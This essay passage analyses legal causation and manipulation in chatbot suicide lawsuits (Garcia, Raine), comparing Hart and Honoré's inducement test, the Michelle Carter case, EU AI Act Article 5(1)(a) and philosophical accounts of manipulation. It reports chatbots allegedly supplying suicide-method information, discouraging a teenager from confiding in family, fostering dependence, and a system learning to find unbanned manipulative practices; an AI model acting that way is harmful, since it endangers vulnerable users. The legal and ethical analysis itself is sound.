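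American courts traditionally treated suicide as such an act, so that the person who died was the legal cause of the death. They made exceptions when the defendant's wrong had put the person in a mental state where he could not control his actions, or when the defendant had a special duty to protect him, as a hospital has towards a patient. Many courts also hold that an act doesn't break the chain of causation if it is something the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a jailer who ignores a prisoner's obvious risk of suicide can't use the fact that the prisoner acted deliberately as a defense.

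Inducing someone to act is a further exception, and the one closest to directing an intention. For Hart and Honoré, one person induces another's act if, roughly:

1. The other person understands what the first has said or done.
2. It is at least part of his reason for acting.
3. He forms the intention to act only afterwards.
4. The first person meant him to do it.

A person who is induced to act may still be quite free, so inducement doesn't require any damage to his judgement. The man from the water tower meets all four conditions. The psychiatrist had first refused to admit him, but then understood what the man had done and admitted him because of it, as the man wanted.

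A Massachusetts case shows how the exception can apply to a suicide. Michelle Carter had for some time encouraged her boyfriend by text message to kill himself. When he began an attempt and then stopped, she told him to go on. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. The judge relied on her response after he stopped, reasoning that he had broken the chain of causation and that she then overcame his refusal. Her conduct fits the working definition of directing an intention, because she pressed him again when he no longer intended to act. This was a criminal case about a person, so it doesn't settle what a company owes, but it shows what a court may look for in a transcript.

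For a chatbot, the fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Nobody has shown that either company wanted a user to die, and people disagree about whether software can intend someone to do something. The character's request to "come home" was also ambiguous. The boy may have understood it as an invitation to die, while the system was continuing a romantic scene. If so, he acted on the words, but nobody induced the act in Hart and Honoré's sense.

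OpenAI's point about earlier suicidal thoughts is weaker evidence on the third condition than it may seem. That condition concerns whether Adam Raine had formed a settled intention before the conversations, and a history of suicidal thoughts can't show whether he had. People can think about suicide for years without intending it, and many never act on such thoughts. His messages to ChatGPT over those months are better evidence, as are its replies when he seemed to hesitate.

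But the families don't have to prove inducement, because they sued over negligence and defective design. They can argue that a chatbot that talks to distressed teenagers needs safeguards because some of those teenagers are in danger. On this argument, suicide is the risk that made the design defective, so it doesn't break the chain of causation. The 100 messages about seeking help could support either side, because they show both that the system directed him to other people and that it had repeatedly detected a reason to.

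### Impaired judgement and the authorship of an act

The European and American tests can give different results for the same conversation. The psychiatrist's judgement was intact, so Article 5(1)(a) would not apply even if a machine had trapped her and serious harm had followed. Hart and Honoré would still hold that someone had induced her act. A companion chatbot, on the other hand, might leave a lonely man so sleepless and dependent that he makes ruinous financial decisions, without suggesting any of them. Nobody has induced those decisions, but the chatbot has impaired his ability to decide, which can be enough under the European ban if it used a manipulative technique and the losses were foreseeable.

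Impairment matters in American courts too, because a person's act breaks the chain of causation only if it is free and informed. If a jury found that dependence on a chatbot had left a boy unable to control what he did, his act would no longer protect the company from liability. Unlike under the European ban, however, a family can also win without proving impairment, either by showing inducement or by persuading the court that the company had a duty to prevent exactly this harm.

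The tests also require different evidence. A European authority can act on a system's general tendency before anyone has been harmed, while a family in an American civil case must show that their account of what caused one death is more likely than not to be true. Members of the pension plan and buyers of sponsored books were only slightly more likely than not to have been influenced. Courts are reluctant to decide a case on such averages alone, because more than 40% of the people covered by them would have done the same anyway. A transcript helps because it concerns the person in question, though it records only what he wrote.

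A regulator who can act on what a system is capable of doing, before any harm occurs, may stop a chatbot that would have helped more people than it harmed, and nobody would see the lost benefits. A lawsuit has the advantage of starting from a harm that happened, but it comes too late to prevent that harm, as it did for Garcia and the Raines, who sued after their sons had died.

### A right against manipulation without a strict definition

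In *Manipulation*, Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right not to be manipulated. He first distinguishes manipulation from coercion, lying and deception. Coercion is usually blunt and depends on people knowing about the threat. A lie is a statement that the speaker doesn't believe and wants others to believe. Deception is broader than lying, since a seller can mislead without saying anything false. His examples of possible manipulation include a feed that uses AI to maximise engagement and a hotel that advertises a room for $200 and adds $90 in fees. He offers two accounts of manipulation and doubts that any single definition will cover every case.

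According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein argues that the law needs only an approximate definition of manipulation, provided it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. In an earlier article, *Manipulation as Theft* (2021), he warned that a general legal right against manipulation could be too vague and too broad, and suggested starting with bans on particular practices. Hidden fees are a natural candidate, because they take people's money without their real consent. With specific bans, companies know what they may not do, but a system that learns from each refusal may find a practice that nobody has yet banned.

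Shlomo Cohen goes further and holds that manipulation has no strict definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an influence is more or less manipulative depending on features such as getting into the target's head, exploiting her vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, having effects she doesn't want and departing from what one would expect in the situation. Most of these come in degrees, and an influence can have several without the others. Felicia Ackerman argued similarly in 1995 that no single feature on such a list is necessary or sufficient.

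If they are right, any legal boundary will be partly arbitrary. That isn't a decisive objection, since the law also sets an age of adulthood even though people mature gradually. Cohen's view is a bigger problem for a general ban on manipulation. He doesn't think manipulation is even typically bad, because it includes much of the tact that makes social life bearable, such as putting a nervous guest at ease. The EU's requirement of significant harm avoids banning such tact, but it also allows manipulation that wrongs people without hurting them much.

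Anne Barnhill does without a definition of manipulation because people can examine the feature that prompts a complaint without first agreeing on what the word means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Gibert likewise argues that important moral questions about manipulation don't require a definition of it. A regulator applying Article 5(1)(a) can follow this advice only in part, because the Act uses the word "manipulative" and a company facing a large fine can demand to know what it means.

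An American jury has more freedom. In a case like Raine, it could consider separately whether a chatbot should give a distressed teenager information about suicide methods, whether it should discourage him from talking to his family, and whether it should continue the conversation after the company's own monitoring has flagged him hundreds of times. The jury could find the design defective on any of these grounds without deciding whether the chatbot manipulated him.
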